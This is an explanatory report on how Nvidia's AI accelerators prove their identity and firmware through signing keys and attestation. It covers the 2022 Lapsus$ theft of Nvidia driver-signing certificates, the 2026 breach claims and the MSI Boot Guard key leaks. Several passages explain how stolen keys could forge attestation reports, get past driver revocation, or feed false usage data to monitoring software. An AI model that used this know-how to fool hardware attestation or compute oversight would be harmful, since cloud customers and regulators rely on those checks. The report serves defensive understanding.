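# Stolen vendor signing keys and layered trust in AI hardware

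## The keys a chip vendor holds and what each one proves

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Most users rent them remotely, so nearly everything they know about a given chip reaches them as data, including whether it is a genuine Nvidia H100, whether its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) is a version Nvidia released, and whether the server's driver came from Nvidia. Users can trust this data only because it carries digital signatures that trace back to a few secret keys the vendor holds.

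Thieves took two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates in 2022, and other vendors have lost other kinds of keys. The harm depends mostly on which key was lost, because a vendor has several and each one proves something different.

### Signatures, certificates and chains

A key pair is two large numbers that a program generates together. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the signing key, private. The owner can use the signing key to compute a short string, called a signature, from any file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if even one bit of the file changes. For the key sizes used on accelerators, no publicly known method can derive the signing key from the public key in a practical amount of time.

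Signing software first reduces a file to a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares, and then signs the hash rather than the whole file.

A valid signature shows that whoever made it had the signing key, but not who that was. A certificate links the key to a name. It is a small file that pairs a name with a public key, and an issuer signs it to confirm that the two belong together. Checking the issuer's signature requires the issuer's public key, which may come in a certificate from another issuer, and so on. This chain of certificates ends at a root key, which the checker trusts because it already has the public half, either shipped with the software or built into the hardware by a manufacturer. The root's own certificate is self-signed, and that signature proves nothing, because anyone can make a self-signed certificate with "Nvidia" in the name field.

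A "stolen certificate" means a stolen private key, since the certificate itself is public. The owner still has the key after the theft, and no test can distinguish the thief's signatures from the owner's. What the thief can do also depends on the key's position in the certificate chain, because a key at the bottom can sign in only one name, while a key that issues certificates can create certificates for new names.

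### From power-on to a verified report

Nvidia has never published a full account of how an H100 gets from power-on to a state that an outsider can check. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced one together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, the open-source parts of the driver, and messages they intercepted between the driver and the chip.

When the GPU powers on, a small processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor, starts running code from read-only memory. This code is a good foundation because nobody can change it after manufacture, but that also means any flaws in it can't be repaired. Some boards have a separate security chip that starts even earlier. In a developer-forum thread on the H100's boot order, an Nvidia engineer explained that this chip controls the board's flash memory and authenticates the security processor's firmware, which the GPU's read-only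 code then authenticates again.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver then sends the security processor a message with the location in memory of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware only if it is valid. That firmware then checks and launches the larger program that manages the GPU. This start-up process, in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid, is called secure boot. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware blocks any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

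The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware it is supposed to authenticate, so a thief could put any key there. The check is useful only if the chip has its own way of recognizing the right key. Chips commonly hold a hash of that key in read-only memory or in fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never changed back. The kernel documentation does not cover how Nvidia does it.

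Alongside these checks, the GPU hashes each important piece of code or configuration and stores the hash for later reporting. Each hash is called a measurement, and an H100 report has room for 64 of them.

The chip also needs its own key to sign the report. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each GPU. The chip computes a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware, and signs reports with it. Changing that firmware changes the attestation key.

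Attestation is the whole business of producing such a signed report and having someone check it. The program that does the checking is the verifier. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied it runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and it starts by collecting five certificates:

1. the root certificate, which Nvidia signs with its own root key;
2. the model certificate, one level below the root;
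3. the provisioner certificate, for the authority that issues identities to individual chips;
4. the device identity certificate, which identifies one GPU as authentic;
5. the attestation certificate, which the GPU itself signs with its device identity key, and which contains the public half of the attestation key.

The driver supplies the first three certificates in the chain, including the root, and the GPU supplies the last two. A malicious driver could supply a false root with a complete set of false certificates beneath it, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own stored copy. It then checks every signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether any of the certificates is no longer valid.

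The verifier then sends the GPU a random number, called a challenge, which the GPU includes in the signed report. Without this step, whoever controls the server could save a good report and present it again later with something else running. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the company's verifiers check, including whether the number in the report matches the one sent, whether secure boot is on, whether the chip's debugging facilities are off, and whether the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate agrees with the one in the report.

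Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements expected from an approved release. The report identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's stored firmware, and the verifier downloads a vendor-signed file of reference values for each. These files have their own certificate chain and root, and the verifier again uses a local copy of the root. If every measurement matches, the customer can start using the GPU. Otherwise, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in its expected state.

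### Approved code and running code

A signature shows who approved a piece of code, while a measurement shows which code is running. An old firmware release with a known security hole still has a valid Nvidia signature, so only the measurement distinguishes it from the current release.

The difference matters most after a theft. Suppose a thief has Nvidia's firmware signing key and nothing else. The thief alters the firmware, signs it and installs it on a GPU. Secure boot lets it run because the signature is valid. But no list of reference values contains the altered code's hash, so a verifier that checks the measurements finds a mismatch.

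The design makes it hard for the forged firmware to pass verification by reporting the official version's hash. The attestation key depends on the firmware measurements, and its certificate carries an identifier of the firmware. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, which describes a network card with a similar scheme, is more explicit than anything Nvidia has published about its GPUs. On that card, one certificate holds a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the next holds a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. If the forged firmware reports the official hash, the report contradicts its certificate, and if it reports its own hash, the comparison with the reference values fails.

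This protection works only if code that the thief cannot replace takes the first measurement, the measurements cover whatever the thief changed, and somebody runs the verifier. In a data center that doesn't use attestation, forged firmware boots with no further check.

Attestation does not check every component, as one Nvidia customer found by accident. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver, the part of the driver with the deepest access to the operating system. Someone replied that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly." Checking the driver requires the operating system's signature check or attestation of the server's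 main processor.

### Six kinds of vendor key

| Key | Who checks its signatures | Where the checker gets the public half | What a thief could forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver signing | The operating system, on loading a driver | Certificates in the operating system or on the motherboard | Malicious software under the vendor's name |
| Firmware signing | The accelerator, at each stage of start-up | Inside the chip, usually as a hash of the key | Firmware that the chip will start |
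| Device identity root, and the issuing keys below it | The verifier | Its own copy of the root certificate | Identities for chips that do not exist |
| One chip's identity and attestation keys | The verifier | Certificates that arrive with the report and lead up to the root | Reports in the name of that chip |
| Reference-value signing | The verifier | Its own copy of a second root certificate | A list that approves altered firmware |
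| Online services | Verifiers, and anyone who relies on their verdicts | An Nvidia web address, or a certificate enclosed with the answer | A passing verdict, or a "good" status for a revoked certificate |

Nvidia's driver signing depends on a system of trust that other companies run. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe motherboards that leave the factory with certificates from operating-system makers such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. During start-up, the operating system checks each driver's signature against these certificates. Drivers have enough privilege that a forged one can take over the computer it runs on, but it cannot make an H100 accept forged firmware, because firmware is checked with a different key.

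The device identity root is the most dangerous key on the list for anyone who relies on attestation. A thief who holds it can use an ordinary computer, without a GPU, to present a certificate for a chip that was never made, copy the expected measurements from Nvidia's public reference files, and sign a report that passes verification. The second check, which catches forged firmware, fails because there is no firmware to measure.

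A thief might not need the root key, either. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes who holds the keys for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack. A central service stores the root key, Nvidia's headquarters holds the key below it, and each factory has multiple instances of the keys that certify individual devices. If GPUs follow the same pattern, as the "provisioner" level in their chain suggests, a key from one factory would be enough to certify an H100 that doesn't exist. The damage would be limited to what that factory's key can certify. Nvidia also spreads the risk by using more than one root key. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a separate root for the identities of a newer line of switch trays.

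The device identity key inside each chip is more valuable than the attestation key. An attestation key belongs to particular firmware, so someone who extracts it can forge reports only for that firmware. The device identity key can certify new attestation keys without limit. Its certificate may also effectively never expire. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for its attestation service, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027.

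A stolen reference-value key does little alone. It lets the thief approve code that the chip still refuses to start, and the thief must also get the false list to a verifier that normally downloads its lists from Nvidia. Together with the firmware signing key it is far more serious, because the forged firmware then passes both checks. Whether one break-in could yield both depends on how separately the vendor keeps them. The certificate chains, at least, are separate, and for networking products Nvidia's *COSE Validation* describes a three-level chain that exists only for signing reference values. The lifetimes can be long. A signer certificate that the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* examined, for an Nvidia network card, runs from 2025 to the end of 2039. (The IETF is the body that sets technical standards for the internet.)

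The online keys are easy to overlook. Many customers do not run a verifier themselves and instead send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia, the service checks the evidence in the cloud and returns a signed token with the result. Customers check the token with a public key that Nvidia provides at a web address. For them, the token's signature replaces checks against all the other keys. A thief who had the matching private key could issue a passing result for any machine, including one that does not exist. Intel's service by default forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and embeds the answer in its own signed result, so a forged result could also end up under Intel's signature.

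A chip vendor also holds a key for signing reports of certificate status. The status service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the example answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. The certificate for the key that signed it ran for three years, from October 2023 to October 2026, and carries a standard marker that exempts it from status checks. The exemption is reasonable because the service can't reliably check its own key. However, a thief who took the key early and could intercept a verifier's traffic might have made a revoked GPU's certificate appear good for most of those three years.

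### Stolen, extracted, bypassed

Rogue firmware on an accelerator, or a false report that a verifier accepts, can come about in three ways that call for different responses.

A thief can take a signing key from the vendor, typically from an office network or a build system, without touching an accelerator. The hardware still works as designed, but it accepts the thief's signatures. Every device that trusts the key is exposed at once. To fix this, the vendor must get all those devices and verifiers to stop accepting the key, which can be slow, or impossible where the public key is fixed in silicon.

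An attacker who has a chip in hand, or who has found a flaw that exposes its secrets, can extract that chip's private key and sign as that chip. The vendor can usually revoke a single identity, but a thousand machines can hold copies of the key and all report as the same GPU unless somebody notices the duplicates. If the extracted secret is one that other chips share, the result is closer to a theft from the vendor. Nvidia does not promise to stop a determined attempt. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside what the design defends against. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe its wiring, which they think would probably wreck the chip.

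In a bypass, a mistake in the checking code lets an attacker run unsigned firmware or skip the check without stealing a key. Replacing the keys doesn't help, because the attacker never used them. The vendor has to correct the code, which is possible if the mistake is in replaceable firmware but not if it is in read-only memory. A bypass can lead to an extraction if the attacker's code gains access to the fused secret, so when a report describes "leaked chip keys", it often takes some reading to tell which failure came first.

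### What rests on the keys

Gu and colleagues stress that the H100's protected mode relies on Intel or AMD technology to protect a virtual machine on the server's main processor. That virtual machine holds the customer's data before the GPU gets it and can configure the GPU, so whoever breaks into it has effectively broken the GPU's protection as well. A customer who trusts an H100 is therefore trusting Intel's or AMD's keys along with Nvidia's. Intel recommends attesting the processor and GPU together, and says GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution.

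The number of signers grows quickly at the cluster level. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five kinds of attesting component in the switch tray of a rack-scale GB200 system: the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the start-up firmware of the tray's own processor, the switch chips, and a security module that covers the operating system's boot loader. The management controller collects signed measurements from all of these except the security module and passes them to an outside verifier. It cannot alter a measurement without invalidating the signature, but it could withhold one.

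Nearly all of this depends on Nvidia. The security chips on these boards chain to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that certificates from anyone else "are not supported." Nvidia chose this restriction, which isn't technically necessary. The ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, uses the term "PKI owner" for any entity that issues device identity certificates under its own root key. A second root under separate control would give a customer a fallback if Nvidia's root key were stolen.

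The overseer in the outermost layer sees none of the hardware. This could be a cloud customer on another continent, or a government that wants to know where exported accelerators are and what they are doing. The overseer receives only signed data and has to rely on every assumption in the layers below. Even when every key is safe, that data leaves some questions unanswered. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation depends on trust in the vendor's keys and does not show where a machine physically is.

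### What Nvidia leaves undocumented

Much of the above is reconstruction, and it has gaps. Gu and colleagues complain that Nvidia shows the GPU's security processors in its diagrams but hardly explains what they do, and that most of the relevant code is closed. When a developer asked about two of these components in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

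Sources disagree about which part of the chip signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that it is a processor called SEC2. They also cite an Nvidia conference talk that attributed the signing to the Foundation Security Processor, and the engineer in the forum thread on boot order placed it in firmware on a third processor, the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues think the choice between the first two makes no difference to security, since both lie inside the trusted boundary. They are right for a customer who trusts everything inside that boundary, but it matters considerably to someone estimating the damage from a stolen firmware key, because a thief with that key can replace firmware that signs reports but cannot replace fixed hardware.

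The same team read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a server controls an H100. With protection switched on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, as expected if the GPU is hiding its control registers. But 1,042 locations still returned other values, and without documentation nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether any of them offers a way around the checks. It is just as hard for outsiders to judge how well the keys are guarded. Nvidia names the service that stores the root key for switch trays, but it has not made public how many people and build machines can sign its GPU firmware.

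## The theft of Nvidia's driver-signing certificates in 2022

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's corporate network and copied a large amount of internal data, including the private keys for two code-signing certificates. Nvidia had used the certificates to sign Windows drivers and other programs. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them, and within days criminals were using them to sign malware.

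### The intrusion and the demands

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on February 23. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*, the company said it had hardened its network, brought in incident-response experts and notified law enforcement. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident* said the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun leaking it. Nvidia had found no ransomware and expected no disruption to its business. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of leaked accounts, lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes, many of which hackers later cracked and circulated.

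The fullest official account of Lapsus$ is *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private-sector experts. As of April 2022, the group had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. Some were teenagers, and the Board received no evidence of ties to any state. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen logins, tricked employees and took over phone numbers to intercept one-time codes. They did not use previously unknown software flaws. Nvidia has not said which of these methods, if any, worked against it.

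Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data and threatened to publish it. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, the group wanted Nvidia to remove the mining limit from its RTX 30 series gaming cards. Nvidia had added the limit, called Lite Hash Rate, during a severe shortage. It slowed cryptocurrency mining so that miners would have less reason to buy cards meant for gamers. The group also wanted Nvidia to make its drivers fully open source. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* gives the deadline as Friday, March 4.

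The extortion failed. The Board reports that the group then offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. It is not known whether anyone bought it. The Board does not name the company, or many other victims, but its footnotes cite news stories about Nvidia. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone ever paid Lapsus$ a ransom, while other experts said some victims had.

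### Malware in Nvidia's name

Lapsus$ published the data in installments. It had released about 20 gigabytes, including both certificates, by the time HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* appeared. The Board puts the eventual total at about 150 gigabytes, so most of the claimed terabyte either stayed private or never existed.

Once the files were public, anyone who downloaded them could sign as Nvidia. On March 3 the security researcher Bill Demirkapi warned on Twitter that Windows still allowed drivers signed with the expired certificates. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* dates the first signed malware to one day after the leak.

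The early samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Petri, a technology news site, listed backdoors, remote-access trojans, the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, and Cobalt Strike Beacon, a remote-control program from a commercial kit for testing network defenses. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* added cryptocurrency miners and a rootkit called KDU. A VirusTotal listing proves that somebody signed a file, but not that a victim ran it, so these lists are better evidence of how quickly people tried the certificates than of how much damage resulted. ThreatDown pointed out that antivirus programs could still recognize known malware by its contents, whatever signature it carried.

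### Why expired certificates still worked

Software publishers normally timestamp their signatures so that a computer doesn't lose its graphics or network driver when a certificate expires. When a publisher signs a file, an independent service signs the date. Software that checks the file years later can then verify that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid, and accept it.

This scheme also limits what a thief can do with an expired certificate. Someone who signs a driver in 2022 with a certificate that expired in 2014 can't get a genuine timestamp from before 2014. A checker that required a timestamp from before the certificate expired would have rejected everything the criminals signed with Nvidia's stolen keys.

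Until 2016, most hardware makers signed their own Windows drivers under a system called cross-signing. A company such as Nvidia bought a certificate from a commercial certificate authority and signed its drivers with a private key that it kept. Microsoft vouched for the authority with a certificate of its own, so Windows could trace a driver's signature through the authority back to Microsoft.

Microsoft tightened the rules with version 1607 of Windows 10. Under Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy*, Windows from that version on refuses new kernel drivers, which run in the core of the operating system, unless Microsoft itself has signed them through its developer portal. But the policy still permits a cross-signed driver if any one of these conditions holds:

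- the computer was upgraded to version 1607 from an earlier release of Windows;
- Secure Boot is off;
- the driver's certificate was issued before July 29, 2015, and chains to a supported certificate authority.

When announcing the change, Microsoft (2016) confirmed that enforcement applied only to fresh installations with Secure Boot on. On those machines, the stolen certificates had to meet the third condition, and both did. One was valid from 2011 to 2014, starting about four years before the cut-off. The other was valid from 2015 to 2018, starting just two days before the cut-off, according to ThreatDown.

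The cut-off applies to the certificate's date of issue, although Microsoft presumably cared about the age of the driver. An old certificate would normally mean an old driver, because honest publishers don't sign new products with a certificate that expired in 2014. But anyone with a stolen signing key could do so, and malware written and signed in March 2022 qualified for an exception meant for old hardware.

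It is less clear how much timestamps mattered in practice. In December 2015, the Windows driver development firm OSR (2015) quoted Microsoft guidance that a driver without a timestamp would work on Windows 10 "until the certificate expires" if its certificate expired after July 29, 2015. By that rule, an unstamped driver signed with Nvidia's second certificate should have stopped loading in 2018. Demirkapi, however, said that Windows still allowed both certificates for drivers. Tom's Hardware reported that all the malware seen in the wild used the older certificate. Windows may have treated the newer one more strictly, or the criminals may just have tried the older one first.

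### Revocation and blocklists

The usual remedy for a stolen certificate is revocation, in which the issuing authority adds its serial number to a public list and software that checks signatures stops accepting it. ThreatDown described several obstacles in this case. Authorities normally revoke only certificates that were compromised before they expired, and these two had expired long before the theft. The revocation also had to reach each computer, which in practice meant waiting for a Windows update to add the certificates to its untrusted list. Revocation could also disable Nvidia's genuine older drivers, which were signed with the same certificates, and ThreatDown thought Microsoft might hesitate for that reason.

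A driver blocklist is more selective because it makes Windows refuse particular drivers even though their signatures are valid. Microsoft can block a single file by its hash, which leaves every other driver alone, but a thief who still has the key can change one byte, sign the file again and get a new hash. Blocking the signer instead stops all the files the thief signs with that key, but it also blocks the genuine drivers signed with it.

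In its first public response, Microsoft left customers to block unwanted drivers themselves. David Weston, its vice president for operating-system security, posted instructions for configuring Windows Defender Application Control, which lets administrators choose which drivers can load, so that it would allow only the Nvidia drivers they wanted. The instructions were useful to companies with security teams but of little use to gamers at home. Nvidia did not answer when TechTarget asked about the certificates.

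The wider fix took longer, and its exact date is hard to establish. In mid-March 2022, ThreatDown was still waiting for Windows to distrust the certificates. By January 18, 2023, when the consultancy Security Risk Advisors published *CS-Paralyzer* (2023), the certificates had been revoked, and modern Windows systems with driver-signature protection would no longer load the malicious driver directly. The delay was therefore between about two weeks and ten and a half months. Even two weeks was a long delay, since the first malware took only a day to appear.

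Microsoft did not close the underlying exception until 2026. It announced in *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) that the April 2026 update would end default trust in all cross-signed drivers, except for a list of widely used and reputable ones. Waxman blames the cross-signing program's requirement that driver makers store and protect their own private keys, which "led to abuse and credential theft." Microsoft had closed the program in 2021 and all its certificates had since expired, but Windows still trusted them in some situations.

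The change covers only Windows Server 2025 and Windows 11 from version 24H2 onward. It starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows only records what the rule would block. To leave this mode, a Windows 11 machine has to run for 100 hours and restart three times. If it loads a cross-signed driver that the policy would reject, the evaluation starts again, so a machine that depends on an unlisted old driver may never get the protection. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* nevertheless describes the rule as the default since April.

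Under the newer system, Microsoft scans each submitted driver for malware and then signs it with its own key. A stolen hardware maker's certificate is therefore no longer enough to produce a driver that Windows will load, because the thief would first have to get the malware past Microsoft's checks. However, far more now depends on Microsoft's own signing keys.

### Use after the revocation

Criminals kept using the Nvidia certificates until at least the end of 2022. That December, Security Risk Advisors helped investigate a break-in where the attackers had loaded a malicious driver, signed with a stolen Nvidia certificate, to interfere with CrowdStrike's security software. The software kept sending data to its console but raised no alerts, so the defenders had little reason to suspect a problem.

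CrowdStrike described a similar attempt by Scattered Spider, a criminal group that was attacking telephone companies and outsourcing firms to reach mobile networks, and said its software blocked it. The company found several versions of the driver. Some were signed with certificates stolen from Nvidia or Global Software LLC, and one was signed with an untrusted test certificate.

The test certificate suggests that the signatures no longer mattered much. In the case that Security Risk Advisors investigated, the attackers got around the revocation by exploiting an old flaw in a genuine Intel driver, a method that also works for unsigned code. The Nvidia signature may still have made security tools less likely to flag the file. But because the attack bypassed the signature check, revoking more certificates would not have stopped it. The attackers also needed to have administrator rights on the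 computer already.

### From the host to the GPU

A kernel driver can read and change the memory of nearly every program on its computer, including security software meant to detect malicious drivers. The driver that CrowdStrike analyzed altered the security software in memory so that certain functions reported success while doing nothing. On a server with accelerators, a malicious driver could copy model weights and data on their way to the GPU, send its own commands to the GPU, and feed false usage figures to monitoring software on the same machine. A protected virtual machine would shield its contents from a driver on the host, but not from one loaded inside the virtual machine.

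The stolen certificates were less useful against AI data centers because most AI servers run Linux, which does not use Microsoft's cross-signing chain. The direct danger was to Windows machines, including the office computers of people who build and administer AI systems.

The stolen certificates could not make a GPU accept altered firmware, because the GPU checks firmware with a different key. TechTarget raised the concern that users might install malware thinking it was a firmware update for their graphics card. Such malware could well have fooled users, but it would have run on the computer, not the card.

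A malicious driver cannot forge an attestation report, although it can delay or discard one on its way to the verifier. But Nvidia's GPU attestation does not check the kernel driver, so the GPU could produce a genuine report even while a malicious driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine.

### No sign that other keys leaked

Every account of the 2022 theft that identifies the keys describes Windows code-signing certificates. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ took a firmware-signing key, a device identity key or any of the keys above them. Henriquez (2022), in *NVIDIA cyberattack affects employee, company information*, reported that the leak also seemed to include data on schematics, drivers and firmware. Such files can help an attacker look for mistakes in Nvidia's code, but they do not let anyone sign a new version of it.

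Lapsus$ probably never had Nvidia's firmware-signing key, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the group published only about 15 percent of what it claimed to have and Nvidia's statements did not list what was taken. The group demanded that Nvidia release an update to remove the mining limit, which would be an odd request if it could already sign firmware for those cards. But it later offered to sell a bypass, and whether the bypass worked is unknown. Such limits can also be removed without the signing key, as people outside Nvidia did in 2026 with the compute and memory limits on a mining card with an A100-class chip.

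### Two breach claims in late 2026

On November 18, 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to the website where it threatens its victims, with a countdown of about ten days. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the listing had no sample files, screenshots or description of what the group had supposedly stolen. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, noted that the group had exaggerated earlier claims, misidentified victims and reused old data. Nazarovas expected that the files were misattributed or that the breach was minor.

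Nvidia opened an investigation, according to *Nvidia investigates ransomware claims as hackers threaten leak* (Mullick, 2026). Days later, *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company was looking into a possible breach at a third party and would "continue to monitor the situation."

A second group, INC Ransom, made a more detailed claim on December 3, saying it had about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia files and would publish them in 21 days, which would be December 24. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) counted 25 images in the post and noted that nobody had independently confirmed the files' origin or authenticity. Naprys (2026), in *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*, mentioned alleged engineering files and executives' contact details. Nvidia had not confirmed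 a breach, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach*, described its leadership as apparently not very bothered.

There is no public evidence that either group took signing keys. INC Ransom's claim would deserve a closer look if the files proved genuine, because some reportedly relate to firmware that runs beneath the operating system. Faisal (2026), in *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data*, lists material on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current data-center platform, as well as drivers, and firmware and debugging files for three server parts: the start-up firmware, the management controller and the programmable logic chips. The 2022 leak exposed keys whose signatures Windows checks, but a Windows update that distrusts a certificate would not be enough to stop forged firmware for these parts.

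## Leaked motherboard firmware keys in 2023 and 2024

Before Windows or Linux starts, a server runs firmware from flash memory on its motherboard. Modern motherboard firmware follows a standard called UEFI and has its own signature checks, with keys that Nvidia does not control. In 2023, extortionists published firmware keys from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. In 2024, researchers announced that hundreds of products from many makers relied on test keys, and that the private half of one had been on GitHub for months. Unlike a forged driver, which has to get past the operating system's checks, forged firmware runs before the operating system and can change it as it loads.

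### The attack on MSI

An extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI in March 2023. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, the group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of source code, private keys, firmware and databases, and demanded $4 million. MSI confirmed the attack in a filing with the Taiwan Stock Exchange. The group then began publishing the files, so MSI presumably didn't pay.

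Most of what is publicly known about the keys comes from Binarly, a firmware-security company that searched the files and compared them with its own collection of firmware. Binarly sells a product that detects leaked keys, so it has an interest in the subject. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, give the company's counts:

- four keys for Intel Boot Guard, affecting 116 MSI devices;
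- 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 MSI products;
- one "Intel OEM key", meant for companies that build computers around Intel's chips, affecting 14 devices from several manufacturers.

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gives the Boot Guard figure as 166. This is probably a typing error, since press reports from May 2023 and the 2025 review both give 116.

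Binarly also compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it. The keys would let someone make convincing forgeries, but neither Binarly nor the press reports describe an attack that used them.

### How Boot Guard checks firmware

Boot Guard is Intel's way of making sure that a motherboard runs only firmware from its maker. It works in four steps:

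1. The processor runs a small program that Intel wrote and signed, called the authenticated code module. This happens before any of the board maker's firmware runs.
2. The module reads the key manifest, a short file that the board maker signed. It hashes the maker's public key and compares the result with a hash that the maker burned into fuses in the chipset. If they match, it checks the manifest's signature with that key.
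3. The key manifest holds the hash of a second public key. With this second key, the module checks another signed file, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest holds the hash of the initial boot block, which is the first piece of the maker's firmware. The module hashes the block and compares the two. If they match, the firmware has passed.

If a thief took only the second key, the maker could generate a replacement and sign a new key manifest that lists it. But the MSI files contained private keys for both manifests. Anyone who has both can sign altered firmware that passes every step, which according to Binarly makes Boot Guard "completely ineffective" on the affected boards.

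The keys were free once Money Message had published them, but the attacker still has to get the altered firmware into the board's flash memory, which takes physical access or deep control of the software already running on the machine.

Intel told BleepingComputer that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that "these are not Intel signing keys." This limits the damage considerably, because nobody can use the leaked keys to replace Intel's own module in the first step, and a board with a different hash in its fuses will reject anything signed with them. Binarly's counts suggest that the leak affected only particular boards from several makers, although its chief executive, Alex Matrosov, said at the time that the whole Intel ecosystem was affected.

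### Keys that several makers shared

A leak at one company can expose another company's products because hardware makers reuse each other's keys. The first clear case came in 2022, when someone put six gigabytes of Lenovo firmware code for Intel's Alder Lake processors on GitHub, by mistake or on purpose. The leak included five Boot Guard private keys and a key for Intel's sensor-hub firmware. Together, the keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

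Binarly had never before seen two makers use the same Boot Guard key, and it suspected that Intel was generating keys for some of its customers. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Intel's claim that each manufacturer generates its own keys, and Intel did not address the shared key in its public statement.

Binarly also found the Intel OEM key from the MSI files in ASUS source code and on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. On the older platform that uses it, the key signs the boot policy manifest and other parts of the firmware. It can also authorize a debugging mode that lets someone with a USB connection control what the processor executes. Binarly thinks the key may be left over from pre-production versions, and finished products ought to reject such keys.

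Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their own names, exposed two of its Boot Guard private keys by including them, unencrypted, in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani found the keys in early 2025 and matched them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

### Why the fused hash stays

MSI can use new keys for boards it has not made yet, but not for boards it has sold, because their fuses permanently hold the hash of the old public key. Firmware signed under a new root would fail the second step on those boards.

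The maker therefore cannot replace the leaked key on these boards. Even to fix an unrelated bug, it has to sign the update with a key that criminals also have. This explains why makers kept releasing firmware that relied on leaked keys. When Matrosov and Pagani scanned their collection by release date, they found that the share of firmware relying on leaked Boot Guard keys peaked around 2023, but that some firmware released in 2025 still relied on them. Security experts interviewed for Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* had expected this. An owner who wants Boot Guard to work again has to replace the hardware.

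The MSI leak probably did little direct harm to AI data centers. Binarly named Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors (Tiger Lake, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake), which go mainly into laptops and desktops. Large accelerator servers generally use Intel Xeon or AMD EPYC processors.

### The four Secure Boot databases

Boot Guard, or AMD's equivalent, checks the motherboard firmware. The firmware in turn checks the operating system's boot loader through UEFI Secure Boot, the feature that PC users know simply as Secure Boot. It keeps its keys in four databases:

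| Database | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Key (PK) | The top key, which should belong to the device's maker or owner | The holder of the current PK |
| Key Exchange Keys (KEK) | Keys of parties that may update the two lists below, such as operating-system makers | The holder of the PK |
| Signature Database (db) | Certificates and hashes of software that may start | The holder of any KEK |
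| Forbidden Signature Database (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of software that must not start | The holder of any KEK |

On most machines db includes certificates from Microsoft, whose 2011 set was due to expire from June 2026, as Supermicro warned its customers.

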